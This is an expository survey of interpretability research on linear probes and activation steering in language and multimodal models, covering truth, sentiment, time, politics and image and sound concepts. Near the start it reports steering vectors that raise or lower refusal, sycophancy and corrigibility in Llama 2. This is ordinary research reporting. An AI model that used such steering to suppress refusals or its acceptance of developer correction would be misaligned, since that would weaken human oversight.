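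Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and options, but the first ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and the second with the letter of the other option. The team recorded the activation at this letter and averaged the differences within pairs to get a steering vector. They did this for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and corrigibility (accepting changes by the developers), in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

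In PCA plots of the 7B model, refusals and non-refusals are mixed at layer 9 but form visible clusters at layer 10, a normalised depth of 0.31. The other behaviours also separate suddenly, about a third of the way through the model.

A plot of this kind could simply reflect the answer letters, since activations at "A" and activations at "B" always form two groups. If "A" were the refusing option in every question, refusal and the letter would be the same label. Suppose instead that "A" is the refusing option in a fraction p of the questions. Write a and b for the parts of the activation that come from the two letters, and r and c for the parts that come from refusing and complying. The average difference within pairs is then

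(r − c) + (2p − 1)(a − b).

The letters cancel in the steering vector at p = 0.5, but 40 per cent of the difference between them remains at p = 0.7.

A letter counts as a refusal only if it matches the refusing option, so the label is an exclusive-or of the letter and the order of the options. In a balanced set, the letters alone therefore cannot split the examples by behaviour, and a linear probe cannot read disc colour in Othello-GPT for the same reason. So the jump at layer 10 probably marks where the model has computed what the letter stands for, or where the result has become large enough to appear in a PCA plot.

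To find the best layer for steering, the team added and subtracted each vector at every layer and tested the model on 50 new questions per behaviour. The effect was largest at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7B model (relative depth 0.41), and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model (0.35 to 0.38). At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect, and adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

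Later, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* described an evaluation in which the method was less effective than first reported for a variety of behaviours. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reports that spurious biases contribute substantially to the steering effect for some concepts. A tendency to favour one answer letter would be such a bias.

The vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones. Its effect fell steeply around layer 17 (0.53). Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has by then used the information for further processing. The activations also grow from layer to layer while the vector's length stays fixed, so adding it has less effect at later layers, but this growth is too gradual to explain the steep drop.

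Steering from "yes" to "no" in LLaVA worked best at the last layer, and the token position may account for much of the contrast with Llama. The Llama vectors come from the answer letter, where the next token is usually a closing bracket whichever letter came before, so information about refusal is of little use in the last layer at this position. The model chooses between "A" and "B" one position earlier, so a vector taken from the last layer at the letter would do little to change that choice.

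*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to study eight kinds of social bias in Mistral 7B Instruct. The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In one question, the police stop a car with two named people in it, and the model has to identify the driver, although the text doesn't indicate who it was. The two prompts in each pair end with different answer letters, and the letter in the positive prompt corresponds to the less stereotypical answer.

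A logistic regression classifier, a common type of linear probe, separated the two groups much better at layer 13 than at layer 7 for age, appearance and nationality. For all eight kinds of bias, separation emerged at layer 13 or 14 (0.41 to 0.44). When the team steered at each layer in turn, the model's accuracy on BBQ also rose at layer 13, so they used only layers 13 and 14 from then on. Steering raised the average accuracy on test questions from 52.1 to 65.0 per cent, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50.7 to 46.8 per cent. The right answer to half of the BBQ questions is that the text does not settle the matter, so the vector may partly represent declining to guess.

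### Truth and sentiment

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple true and false statements from templates, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". To find out where Llama 2 might represent whether a statement is true, they ran it on two prompts. The last statement in the first prompt falsely placed Chicago in Canada, and the last statement in the second correctly placed Toronto in Canada. They replaced one activation at a time in the first run with its counterpart from the second, and measured how the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" changed.

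In the 13B model, replacing activations had an effect at the name of the city, the end of the statement and the last token before the answer. At the last token, the logit lens gives words such as "true", so the effect there is another case of the late separation of answer words. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for truth at the end of the statement. They used the full stop's activation after layer 15 of 40 (0.38), the last layer at which replacing it still made a clear difference.

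True and false statements separate clearly in PCA plots at this layer. Plots for other layers show no structure in the earliest layers, then rapid separation in the early middle layers. Statements that join two claims with "and" separate in later layers.

In early layers, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and statements with "not" separate along the same direction but with the true and false sides reversed. The directions for the two kinds of statement are roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and align in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early feature is something like close association, since Paris and France are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

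On this interpretation, truth is another exclusive-or, of association and negation. A probe trained only on positive statements can succeed in early layers by detecting association, but it will classify negated statements backwards. The first layer that separates true from false statements therefore depends on whether the dataset includes negations.

The probes are unlikely to have detected only how probable a text is, because truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, but probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the 13B and 70B models.

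To test whether the model uses the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added it at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They measured how far the model's answers moved towards its normal answers for the opposite kind of statement, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means vector from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 on false statements about Spanish words and 0.97 on true ones. A logistic regression probe's direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified these statements about equally well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the best direction for reading truthfulness likewise changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means, at the same level of side effects.

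Simple sentiment can also be read early, while more complex sentiment takes further layers. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, computed directions from positive and negative adjectives in short template reviews. After the first layer of GPT-2 small, such a direction picked out positive and negative words in ordinary web text. As judged by GPT-4, the best direction was right for 89 per cent of the tokens with the most extreme scores. This is expected so close to the input, because a word like "horrible" is negative in itself.

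The sentiment of a phrase depends on context. In "Don't doubt it", the sentiment score of "doubt" starts out negative but turns positive in later layers. Across 27 examples with negation, 78 to 100 per cent of these scores changed sign between layers 1 and 10 of 12, depending on how the sentiment direction was computed.

The next test ran Pythia-1.4B on phrases from real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues swapped only the sentiment component of the activations between a positive and a negative phrase. This worked best near the middle of the model, where the best direction flipped the model's answer in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random direction. They speculate that models form abstract concepts in the intermediate layers. However, the test measures how much the output depends on the direction at each layer, and that dependence can fall in late layers even if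 sentiment remains just as separable.

They also found that the model stores sentiment at tokens that express none themselves, such as commas. When they removed the sentiment direction at every position, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on the reviews, and almost half of this loss came from commas alone. Attention evidently carries the information from these tokens to later positions, which is possible only while some attention layers remain.

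More recent evidence on decoding sentiment shows a less distinct peak. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Di Palma and colleagues (2025), whose linear probes decoded sentiment across layers and model sizes in the Llama family. It also notes that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment.

### Place, time and politics

Place and time have numbers as labels, so a probe predicts a latitude or a year instead of a class. Any cut-off in the predicted value defines a hyperplane, for example one that separates places north of a certain latitude from places south of it. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe predicts on new examples. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

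In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama 2 and Pythia models. They then trained linear probes to predict locations or dates from the activation at the last token. The probes' R² rose smoothly over the first half of the layers, then plateaued. 60% of the way through the layers of Llama 2 70B, it was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.89 for release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.36 for places in New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did barely better, which suggests that little of the information requires a nonlinear probe.

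A probe could also learn the geography from its labels rather than from the model, by recognising each country and learning its coordinates. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They scored each prediction by the fraction of all places that were closer to it than the correct place was, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in the missing country. The probe placed them in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates. The model seems to represent some geography, while the probe learns part of the conversion to latitude and longitude.

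Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used the same data to compare reading with steering in Llama 2 7B. Readability again levelled off after the first half of the model. To test steering, Modell changed the activation at the last token of each of 1,400 song, film and book titles to represent a different year, then asked the model for the release date. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14 (0.25 or 0.44), depending on the work's decade of release. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone from layer 20 on (0.63), although the year was still as readable as before.

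This is probably because later positions have already copied the relevant information from the title by then. The model produces the year at a later position, and a change to the title can reach that position only through attention. A steering vector at the position that predicts the year might still work in the last layers, as it did for one-word answers in LLaVA.

Lee and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found probing and steering for political perspective most effective in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The profile was different in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on this model to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 190,491 of their tweets. The probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 of 32 (relative depth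 0.44) and then rose slowly to 0.945 at the deepest layer.

The probe therefore predicts party best at the end of this model, but only slightly better than in the middle. If the same politicians' tweets were in both the training and test sets, the probe may also have learned to recognise individual writers.

Tam nevertheless steered at layer 18 (0.56), arguing that a change at the last layer would leave no later computation to shape the text, but reports no comparison of steering at different layers. The prompt "Medicare for All would" led to praise for universal coverage when Tam steered left and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam steered right. With a prompt about repealing Obamacare, the model generated arguments against repeal in both cases. It also generated fake quotations from real politicians that fit the chosen side. Tam describes such patterns across 150 prompts but gives no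 success rate.

*Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Lee and colleagues report that both probing and steering were most effective at layer 15 (relative depth 0.54) of a 28-layer model, which must be the Qwen model.

### The gap between theory and experiment

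The table gives the layers as normalised depths.

| Concept and study | Model | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and other behaviours (Panickssery and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B Chat | Appears at about 0.3 | Best at 0.41 |
| Social bias (Siddique and colleagues) | Mistral 7B Instruct | Appears at 0.41 to 0.44 | Improves at 0.41 |
| Truth (Marks and Tegmark) | Llama 2 13B | Appears in early middle layers | Tested up to 0.38 |
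| Sentiment of phrases (Tigges and colleagues) | Pythia-1.4B | No score by layer | Best near the middle |
| Release dates (Modell) | Llama 2 7B | Rises to about 0.5, then level | Best at 0.25 or 0.44, none from 0.63 |
| Political party (Tam) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | High from 0.44, highest at the end | Tested only at 0.56 |
| Six behaviours (Agarwal and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Best at 0.54 | Best at 0.54 |

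Because of such results, Lee and colleagues see a gap between experiments and theories about the final layer. In their reading, experiments consistently show the clearest separation, the lowest probe error and the most effective steering at intermediate layers.

The evidence for this pattern is much stronger for steering than for separation. Lee and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark to support the claim that separation is clearest in intermediate layers, but that study shows where truth becomes separable rather than where separation peaks. They also cite Nanda and colleagues for the claim that probe error is lowest in these layers, but probes can read ownership in Othello-GPT almost perfectly up to the last layer. Release dates and party do not become harder to read towards the last layers either. Only Kim and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues report that probes work best in the middle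 layers.

Weaker separation in late layers would not contradict the theory either, because the theory covers only the choice of the next word. Truth measured at a full stop and refusal measured at an answer letter are not choices of the next word.

The explanation of steering from Othello-GPT also fits text models. A change comes too late once the rest of the model has used the concept. In Modell's results, the year could still be read after steering had stopped working.

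It is harder to explain why some probes get worse in late layers. The last layers may discard information that does not help predict the next token. Results from Othello-GPT offer some support, since whose turn it is seems to become harder to read at the last layer, while legal moves become easier. The most direct test would be to train probes for the next word and for another concept on the same activations, but none of the text studies in the table does this.

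Alternatively, the concept may remain while other contributions to the activations grow larger. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations generally grow exponentially in length from layer to layer. A concept whose contribution stays the same size would become harder to see in PCA plots, but a good probe could still detect it. Comparing methods at every layer would show whether this happens. Tam compared them at layer 18, where the difference-of-means direction reached an AUROC of 0.715 and the trained probe reached 0.945.

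Skean and colleagues (2025) address the related question of why the last layer often gives poorer embeddings (vectors that represent a text for use in other tasks) than intermediate layers. They explain this using information theory, geometry and the stability of the representations. Lee and colleagues accept this explanation for the quality of intermediate layers but still consider it an open problem why the structure there is linear.

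Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested whether a model might learn to separate true from false statements because doing so helps it predict later text. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Experiments with pretrained language models supported the pattern. If truth is useful mainly for predicting later text, it should be readable before the last attention layer, but a one-layer model cannot show how early.

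### Circles, spirals and rare relations

The weekday circle, the counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, appears in intermediate layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The days on it can still be separated linearly. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), and no day except Monday has a larger first coordinate. The line where the first coordinate is 0.8 therefore separates Monday from all other days.

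A line can also separate any group of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because a line cuts a circle into only two arcs.

Steering is harder. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), should give Friday. Instead it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is off the circle and in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, and adding a fixed vector cannot produce one.

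Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues list this result under the final layer, which accounts for most of the nonlinear representations in their survey. The spiral is therefore more direct evidence than the circle against the claim that late layers are linear.

Hyperplanes can still separate many sets of numbers arranged in a spiral. Suppose the spiral rises along an axis and completes one turn every ten numbers. A plane perpendicular to the axis separates numbers above 50 from those below, and a plane parallel to the axis separates numbers ending in 3 from all others. Adding ten moves every number by the same vector along the axis, but the vector for adding one depends on the number's last digit. At the last layer, the boundary between two single-token answers, such as "41"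 and "42", is also flat, however the numbers are arranged.

A curve can make more concepts linearly separable than a straight line can. If the years lay on a straight line, no single linear boundary could separate the 1970s from both the 1960s and the 1980s. But if the three decades lie at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the line where the second coordinate is 0.5 separates the 1970s from the other two. Modell found a curve of this kind for release dates in Llama 2 7B, and the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s were approximately linearly separable along it.

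Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital, using GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Their question was whether one linear map can turn the activation for any country into the one for its capital. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the test has the form

h_object(L) = W h_subject(l) + b,

where h_subject(l) comes from an intermediate layer, h_object(L) comes from the last layer, and W and b are the same for every pair. Such a map tends to exist when the two names often occur together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. It tends to fail when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives.

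Frequency could therefore explain why some relations in the same model and at the same layers are linear and others are not. But the finding is a correlation, and it does not explain why one layer is more linear than another. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that models can learn both linear and nonlinear relations well. Two chief executives' names can thus be separable as answers at the last layer even if no single linear map takes the companies to those names.

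## Objects and sounds inside multimodal models

In text-only models, truth and refusal become readable only after several layers have combined the words of the prompt. Most multimodal models run images through a separate encoder, so an object in a photograph can be readable before the first layer of the language model. How readable it stays in later layers varies with the model and the token position probed.

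### Image classes in LLaVA-Next

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 that also joins the CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna 7B. The researchers averaged the activations over all image positions at a given layer and trained a linear probe to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Probes from layers throughout the language model did about as well as linear classifiers trained on dedicated image models such as DINO, so object classes are readable long before the late layers. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, so its features probably separate many objects already.

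To test whether the model uses such directions, the team computed difference-of-means vectors for 50 random pairs of classes. They added each vector at every image position to steer pictures of one class towards the other, and GPT-4o-mini graded the resulting descriptions for coherence and closeness to the target. When the team steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. When they steered a picture of two lions towards "backpack", it described two people in lion costumes and, at a higher strength, two people with backpacks. The vectors changed the object described but preserved other details of the scene, such as the number of figures.

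Steering worked best in the early to middle layers and weakened after that. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the model no longer uses the image positions in late layers, so they set all activations at those positions to zero, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 of 32 (a normalised depth of 0.38) it had almost no effect on their coherence. Coherence is a lenient measure, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well. The steering results also suggest that late layers make little use of the image positions, but questions with right answers would test this better.

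### With and without a separate encoder

Some newer multimodal models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B passes image patches and short sound frames through a lightweight projection directly into the language model's layers. Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 discrete tokens and processes them like words. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) compares such models with conventional ones.

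They chose 31 concepts that can be both seen and heard, such as a cow, a siren and a knock on a door, and collected 40 photographs and 40 recordings of each. For every layer, they averaged the activations over the image or audio positions and trained a linear probe on three-quarters of the examples. That left 310 photographs and 310 recordings for testing. A random guess would be right 3.2 per cent of the time.

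| Model and input | Separate encoder | Accuracy at layer 0 (%) | Accuracy in later layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, images | Yes | 94.2 | Not needed to reach a high score |
| Gemma 4 12B, images | No | 8.4 | 95.5 at layer 21 |
| EVE, images | No | 23.5 | 92.6 at layer 23 |
| Fuyu, images | No | 9.7 | 91.3 at layer 32 |
| Qwen2-Audio, sounds | Yes | 96.8 | Above 97 |
| Gemma 4 12B, sounds | No | 5.2 | 87.7 at layer 6, 36.1 at the end |

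Layer 0 is the input to the language model, so the scores of 94.2 and 96.8 per cent measure how linearly separable the concepts already are in the output of the encoder and connector. Without an encoder, the language model has to make the concepts separable itself. Gemma has 48 layers, and its image probe peaks at a normalised depth of 0.44. Fuyu has 36 layers and peaks late, at 0.89, although the curve may have been almost flat before that. Chameleon also starts low, peaks at layer 8 and then declines.

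Ogata and Nakashima call the layers that do this work a "virtual encoder". For further evidence, they compared how each layer and the image encoder DINOv2 arrange the photographs relative to one another. The first layers of Gemma, EVE and Fuyu most resembled DINOv2's layers 0 to 2, and deeper layers resembled its deeper layers. But layer 0 of Qwen3-VL already most resembled DINOv2's layer 19. Removing fine detail from the photographs also changed their arrangement about twice as much at Gemma's first layer as at its last, as expected if the early layers process edges and textures.

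The models differ in size and training data as well as in whether they have an encoder, so the encoder may not explain every difference between their curves. The gap at layer 0 is easier to explain, because a light projection of raw pixels does little to make objects linearly separable, whereas an encoder has many layers in which to do so.

### How Gemma loses its sounds

The fall in Gemma's audio accuracy from 87.7 to 36.1 per cent is much harder to explain. Later layers must add something that cancels or swamps the sound concepts. The arrangement of the recordings also changes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its similarity to the arrangement in a dedicated audio encoder rises from 0.00 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layers 4 and 5, then falls to 0.23 at the final layer.

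Ogata and Nakashima propose that a perceived concept stays readable if the model moves it into the directions used for language. They used PCA to find the 20 directions along which the activations vary most at each layer, separately for images, sounds and written descriptions. They measured how far two sets of directions overlap, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Random sets would score about 0.06. The overlap between images and text in Gemma rose from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 19, then fell. The overlap between sounds and text averaged only 0.14.

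Ogata and Nakashima acknowledge that this is a correlation across two kinds of input in one model. They did not change the overlap to test whether readability would change with it. Chameleon fits the proposal in one respect: its image–text overlap never exceeded 0.091, and its image concepts also became less readable in later layers. But Chameleon can answer questions about images, so a model can evidently use image concepts without moving them into the main language directions.

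The probes' small training sets may also have contributed to the fall. Each probe learned from only 30 recordings per concept, and a concept that accounts for little of the variation is hard to find with so few examples. The figure of 36.1 per cent may therefore understate how separable the sounds are in Gemma's last layers. Training the same probes on thousands of recordings would show how much of the fall is due to the small training sets.

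### From the image to the final prompt position

All these probes read the image or audio positions, but the model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt. Information about the image can reach that position only through attention, either directly or via the question's tokens.

Ogata and Nakashima measured at which layer this transfer is complete. They showed Gemma 124 of the photographs and asked whether the thing in each was alive. They added strong random noise to the image positions after one layer at a time and left all other positions unchanged. Noise after any layer up to layer 22 reduced accuracy to about 64.5 per cent, the score for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy was about 94 per cent with noise after layer 23 and at least 95 per cent from layer 24 (0.5) on. Making the noise four times as strong did not change the layer at which accuracy recovered. In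 Chameleon, accuracy stayed at the floor through layer 7 and recovered between layers 8 and 11.

In both models, the probe at the image positions did best at about the depth where the model stops depending on those positions. As in the argument about the last layer, an activation at an image position affects the output only if a later position attends to it, so there is little training pressure to keep it readable after that. For sounds, the model stopped depending on the positions at a similar depth, but noise had a much weaker effect, which suggests that Gemma makes little use of the sounds.

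Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning*, probed the final prompt position in Qwen3-VL. The pictures came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured shapes, and the answer to each question was one of eight colours. The probe read the attention output, a(l) in the notation of the first section, rather than the residual stream, so it measured what each layer's attention adds to that position. After training on 8,000 examples, it was right on 98.2 to 98.9 per cent of new ones in deep layers. The average over all layers was 64.4 per cent, so accuracy must be far lower in much of the model.

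Object concepts in Qwen3-VL are highly readable at the image positions from layer 0, while the colour that answers a question becomes readable at the final position only in later layers. The label in the CLEVR test is also the next word, so the high scores in deep layers partly reflect that answer words become separable late.

### Pedestrians and blinkers

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, probed for concepts from the first layer of the image encoder to the last layer of the language model. They tested six models with fewer than four billion parameters, two of which are versions of the same model. They used driving-simulator images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was on the road or which of a truck's blinkers was on.

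At distances up to 20 metres, a linear probe could detect the pedestrian almost perfectly from the middle or late encoder layers onward. It could barely identify the side of the blinker in the encoder, but its accuracy on this task jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent within one or two middle layers of the language model, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Counting showed an intermediate pattern. In Ovis2.5, the score for the number of pedestrians 10 metres away was already 67.6 per cent at layer 12 of the language model and rose to 87.8 per cent by layer 16.

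Averaging over positions explains much of this contrast. A lit blinker on the left adds almost the same vector to the average as one on the right, so the side is hard to recover from the average. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately, the blinker score for Ovis2.5 at 5 metres reached about 85 per cent. The encoder had kept the information about the side in how the vectors were arranged across positions, and the language model later converted it into a form that a probe can read from a single vector.

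That vector is probably the one at the final prompt position, which the probes in the language model also received. If the picture comes before the question, attention cannot carry information from the question back to the picture. The image positions then hold the same activations whatever the user asks, and anything the model computes in response to the question has to appear at a later position.

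The table gives accuracies at 5 metres on the ordinary scale, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The encoder probes used averages over the whole picture at the last encoder layer. The probes in the third column of numbers used only the last token of the prompt, at the last layer.

| Model | Pedestrian, encoder (%) | Blinker side, encoder (%) | Blinker side, final position (%) | Model's own answer on the blinker (%) |
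|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 94.9 | 57.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 98.1 | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.8 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| VST-SFT | 99.5 | 55.7 | 98.1 | 58.0 |
| VST-RL | 99.5 | 55.9 | 99.7 | 81.0 |
| DriveFusionQA | 93.1 | 55.2 | 89.2 | 50.0 |

InternVL3.5 scores the same as a model that always names the same side, yet a hyperplane at its last layer separates the two sides almost perfectly. A different hyperplane evidently determines the model's answer. One of the two VST models, VST-RL, went through an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which raised the model's own accuracy from 58 to 81 per cent but barely changed the probe's. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's use of information it already had.

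The team also used the probes' directions for steering. Steering only the image positions at the language model's first layer removed a pedestrian from the description in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For the blinker, they steered at later layers and included the last token, because by those layers it already contains its own representation of the scene. This changed the side described in 77 to 100 per cent of cases. They counted a case as a success if any of several steering strengths worked, and they did not compare layers systematically.

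### One picture and one question

A concept can become harder to separate linearly at one position while it becomes easier to separate at another. Suppose a model with 32 layers is given an image of a red cube, followed by the question "Is the cube red or blue?" One entry of the activation at the image positions encodes the colour, with +2 for red and −2 for blue. Later layers add contributions unrelated to colour to this entry, so its spread within each class grows. At the final prompt position, the same entry contains no colour information until attention copies half the signal there between layers 8 and 16. Later layers then compute the answer and enlarge the signal.

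If the values are normally distributed and no other entry helps, a probe that splits them at zero has these accuracies:

| After layer | Image positions: signal and spread | Accuracy | Final position: signal and spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±2, spread 1 | 98% | 0, spread 1 | 50% |
| 16 | ±2, spread 2 | 84% | ±1, spread 1 | 84% |
| 24 | ±2, spread 4 | 69% | ±4, spread 2 | 98% |
| 32 | ±2, spread 8 | 60% | ±12, spread 4 | 99.9% |

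Colour seems clearest in early layers when probed at the image positions, but in the last layers when probed at the final position. If the LLaVA plots of "yes" and "no" come from the last prompt token, they cover only the final position.

Changing the question to "What shape is it?" would not change the image columns. But attention would probably not copy the colour to the final position, so accuracy there might stay near 50 per cent at every layer.

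Steering also changes the answer only if it happens before attention copies the colour to the final position. Adding −4 at the image positions after layer 8 is early enough, and it changes the cube's represented colour from red to blue. Adding it after layer 24 still changes the probe's output at the image positions, but the answer remains "red" because the final position already has a copy of the original colour.

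### Do images come to resemble text?

If a language model represents a red cube in a picture and the word "red" along the same direction, a vector computed from text should also work on images. To see how much the representations of images and text overlap, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-Next. These networks express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Human raters examined the pictures and text that activated each feature. The share of features with the same meaning in pictures and text grew with depth over the five layers tested, from layer 8 to layer 24.

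In Gemma 4 12B, as described above, the overlap between the main directions of variation for images and text also grows at first, but it peaks at layer 19 of 48 and then declines. The two results are compatible, because individual features can become more shared while the main directions overlap less. The results may also differ because the models differ.

Image and text representations remain far from identical, even where their overlap grows. Li and colleagues compared the keys and values, the vectors attention uses to find and copy information, in Qwen3-VL 4B and the text-only model Qwen3 4B. For text tokens in both models, the similarity was 0.95 for keys and 0.97 for values, where 1 is a perfect match. Between image tokens in Qwen3-VL and text tokens in Qwen3, it was only 0.34 for keys and 0.59 for values.

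The mismatch matters for methods that read an image position by finding the word it resembles. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, ran a single activation through the model's remaining layers while blocking attention to all other positions, then looked at the most likely words. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the right word for an object, colour or other attribute first appeared among the top ten on average 31 per cent of the way through the layers, compared with 56 per cent for Patchscopes, an earlier method. The logit lens and other linear readouts also tended to find the words later.

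The early layers can still store the concepts linearly, along directions that differ from those for the corresponding words, since a trained linear probe detects objects in Qwen3-VL at layer 0. A poor logit lens score at an image position is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing.

### Steering images with vectors from text

Rajaram and colleagues tried two ways of steering LLaVA-Next from one object class to another using only the class names. One vector was the difference between the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix, and the other was the difference between the activations that the names produce as text at the same layer. Neither vector worked better than a random one at the image positions. They point out that text-like features become common at these positions only in later layers, when the model has stopped using the positions to describe the picture.

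de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, found a similar gap between reading and steering at the input of Qwen3-VL-4B's language model. They tested whether directions could identify an object's colour or material among four options, and whether adding them at the object's positions made the model name a different one.

| Source of the direction | Reading colour (%) | Changing colour (%) | Reading material (%) | Changing material (%) |
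|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the words | 51.7 | 6.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 |
| Probe trained on 16 images per option | 55.0 | 26.0 | 63.6 | 22.5 |
| Word vectors carried back through the model | 72.5 | 83.5 | 78.9 | 82.2 |

The last method starts from the output. Changing the image activations by a small vector d changes the activation that predicts the answer by roughly J·d, where J is a matrix of derivatives for a fixed question, averaged over several images. The logit difference between "pink" and "yellow" then rises by (w_pink − w_yellow) · J·d. For a given length of d, the rise is greatest if d points along

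Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow).

At the last layer, the difference between the two words' columns could serve directly as a steering direction. Here, Jᵀ translates this difference into the directions the model uses at its input. The high success rates show that information from the vocabulary can steer an image well after this translation, even though the words' own embeddings hardly steer it.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had more success with untranslated vectors. They took a vector for "red" from the text-only model Gemma 2 9B and added it to the image positions at layer 20 of 42 (normalised depth 0.48) in PaliGemma2-10B, which is built on Gemma 2 9B. The image was plain yellow-orange. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's top colour word changed first to "orange" and then to "red".

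The contrast may arise because colour is a simpler concept than an object class, or because PaliGemma2, unlike LLaVA-Next, lets image and question tokens attend to each other. The choice of layer may also explain part of it. In Gemma 4 12B, image and text directions overlap most (0.38 to 0.46) at layers 18 to 22, just before the model finishes reading the image positions. If PaliGemma2 has a similar peak, layer 20 is close to it.

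In their main experiments, Gan and colleagues tried to make a multimodal model better at judging spatial relations and counting, rather than change what it detects in an image. For each skill, they collected sentences about it, took the mean activation of the word that expresses the concept, and subtracted the mean activation of the other words. They added the result to the multimodal model's activations, choosing the layer and strength by search. The table shows accuracy on questions about spatial relations.

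| Model | No steering (%) | Text positions (%) | Image positions (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the text positions, where a vector derived from text can be used directly. On counting questions, the same kind of vector raised accuracy by 0 to 2.7 points. All the scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so the largest gain in the table, 7.3 points, would be 11 more correct answers, and the gains in counting would be at most four. Prompting the models to pay attention to spatial relations lowered accuracy by two points in both PaliGemma2 models and raised it by two in Idefics3.

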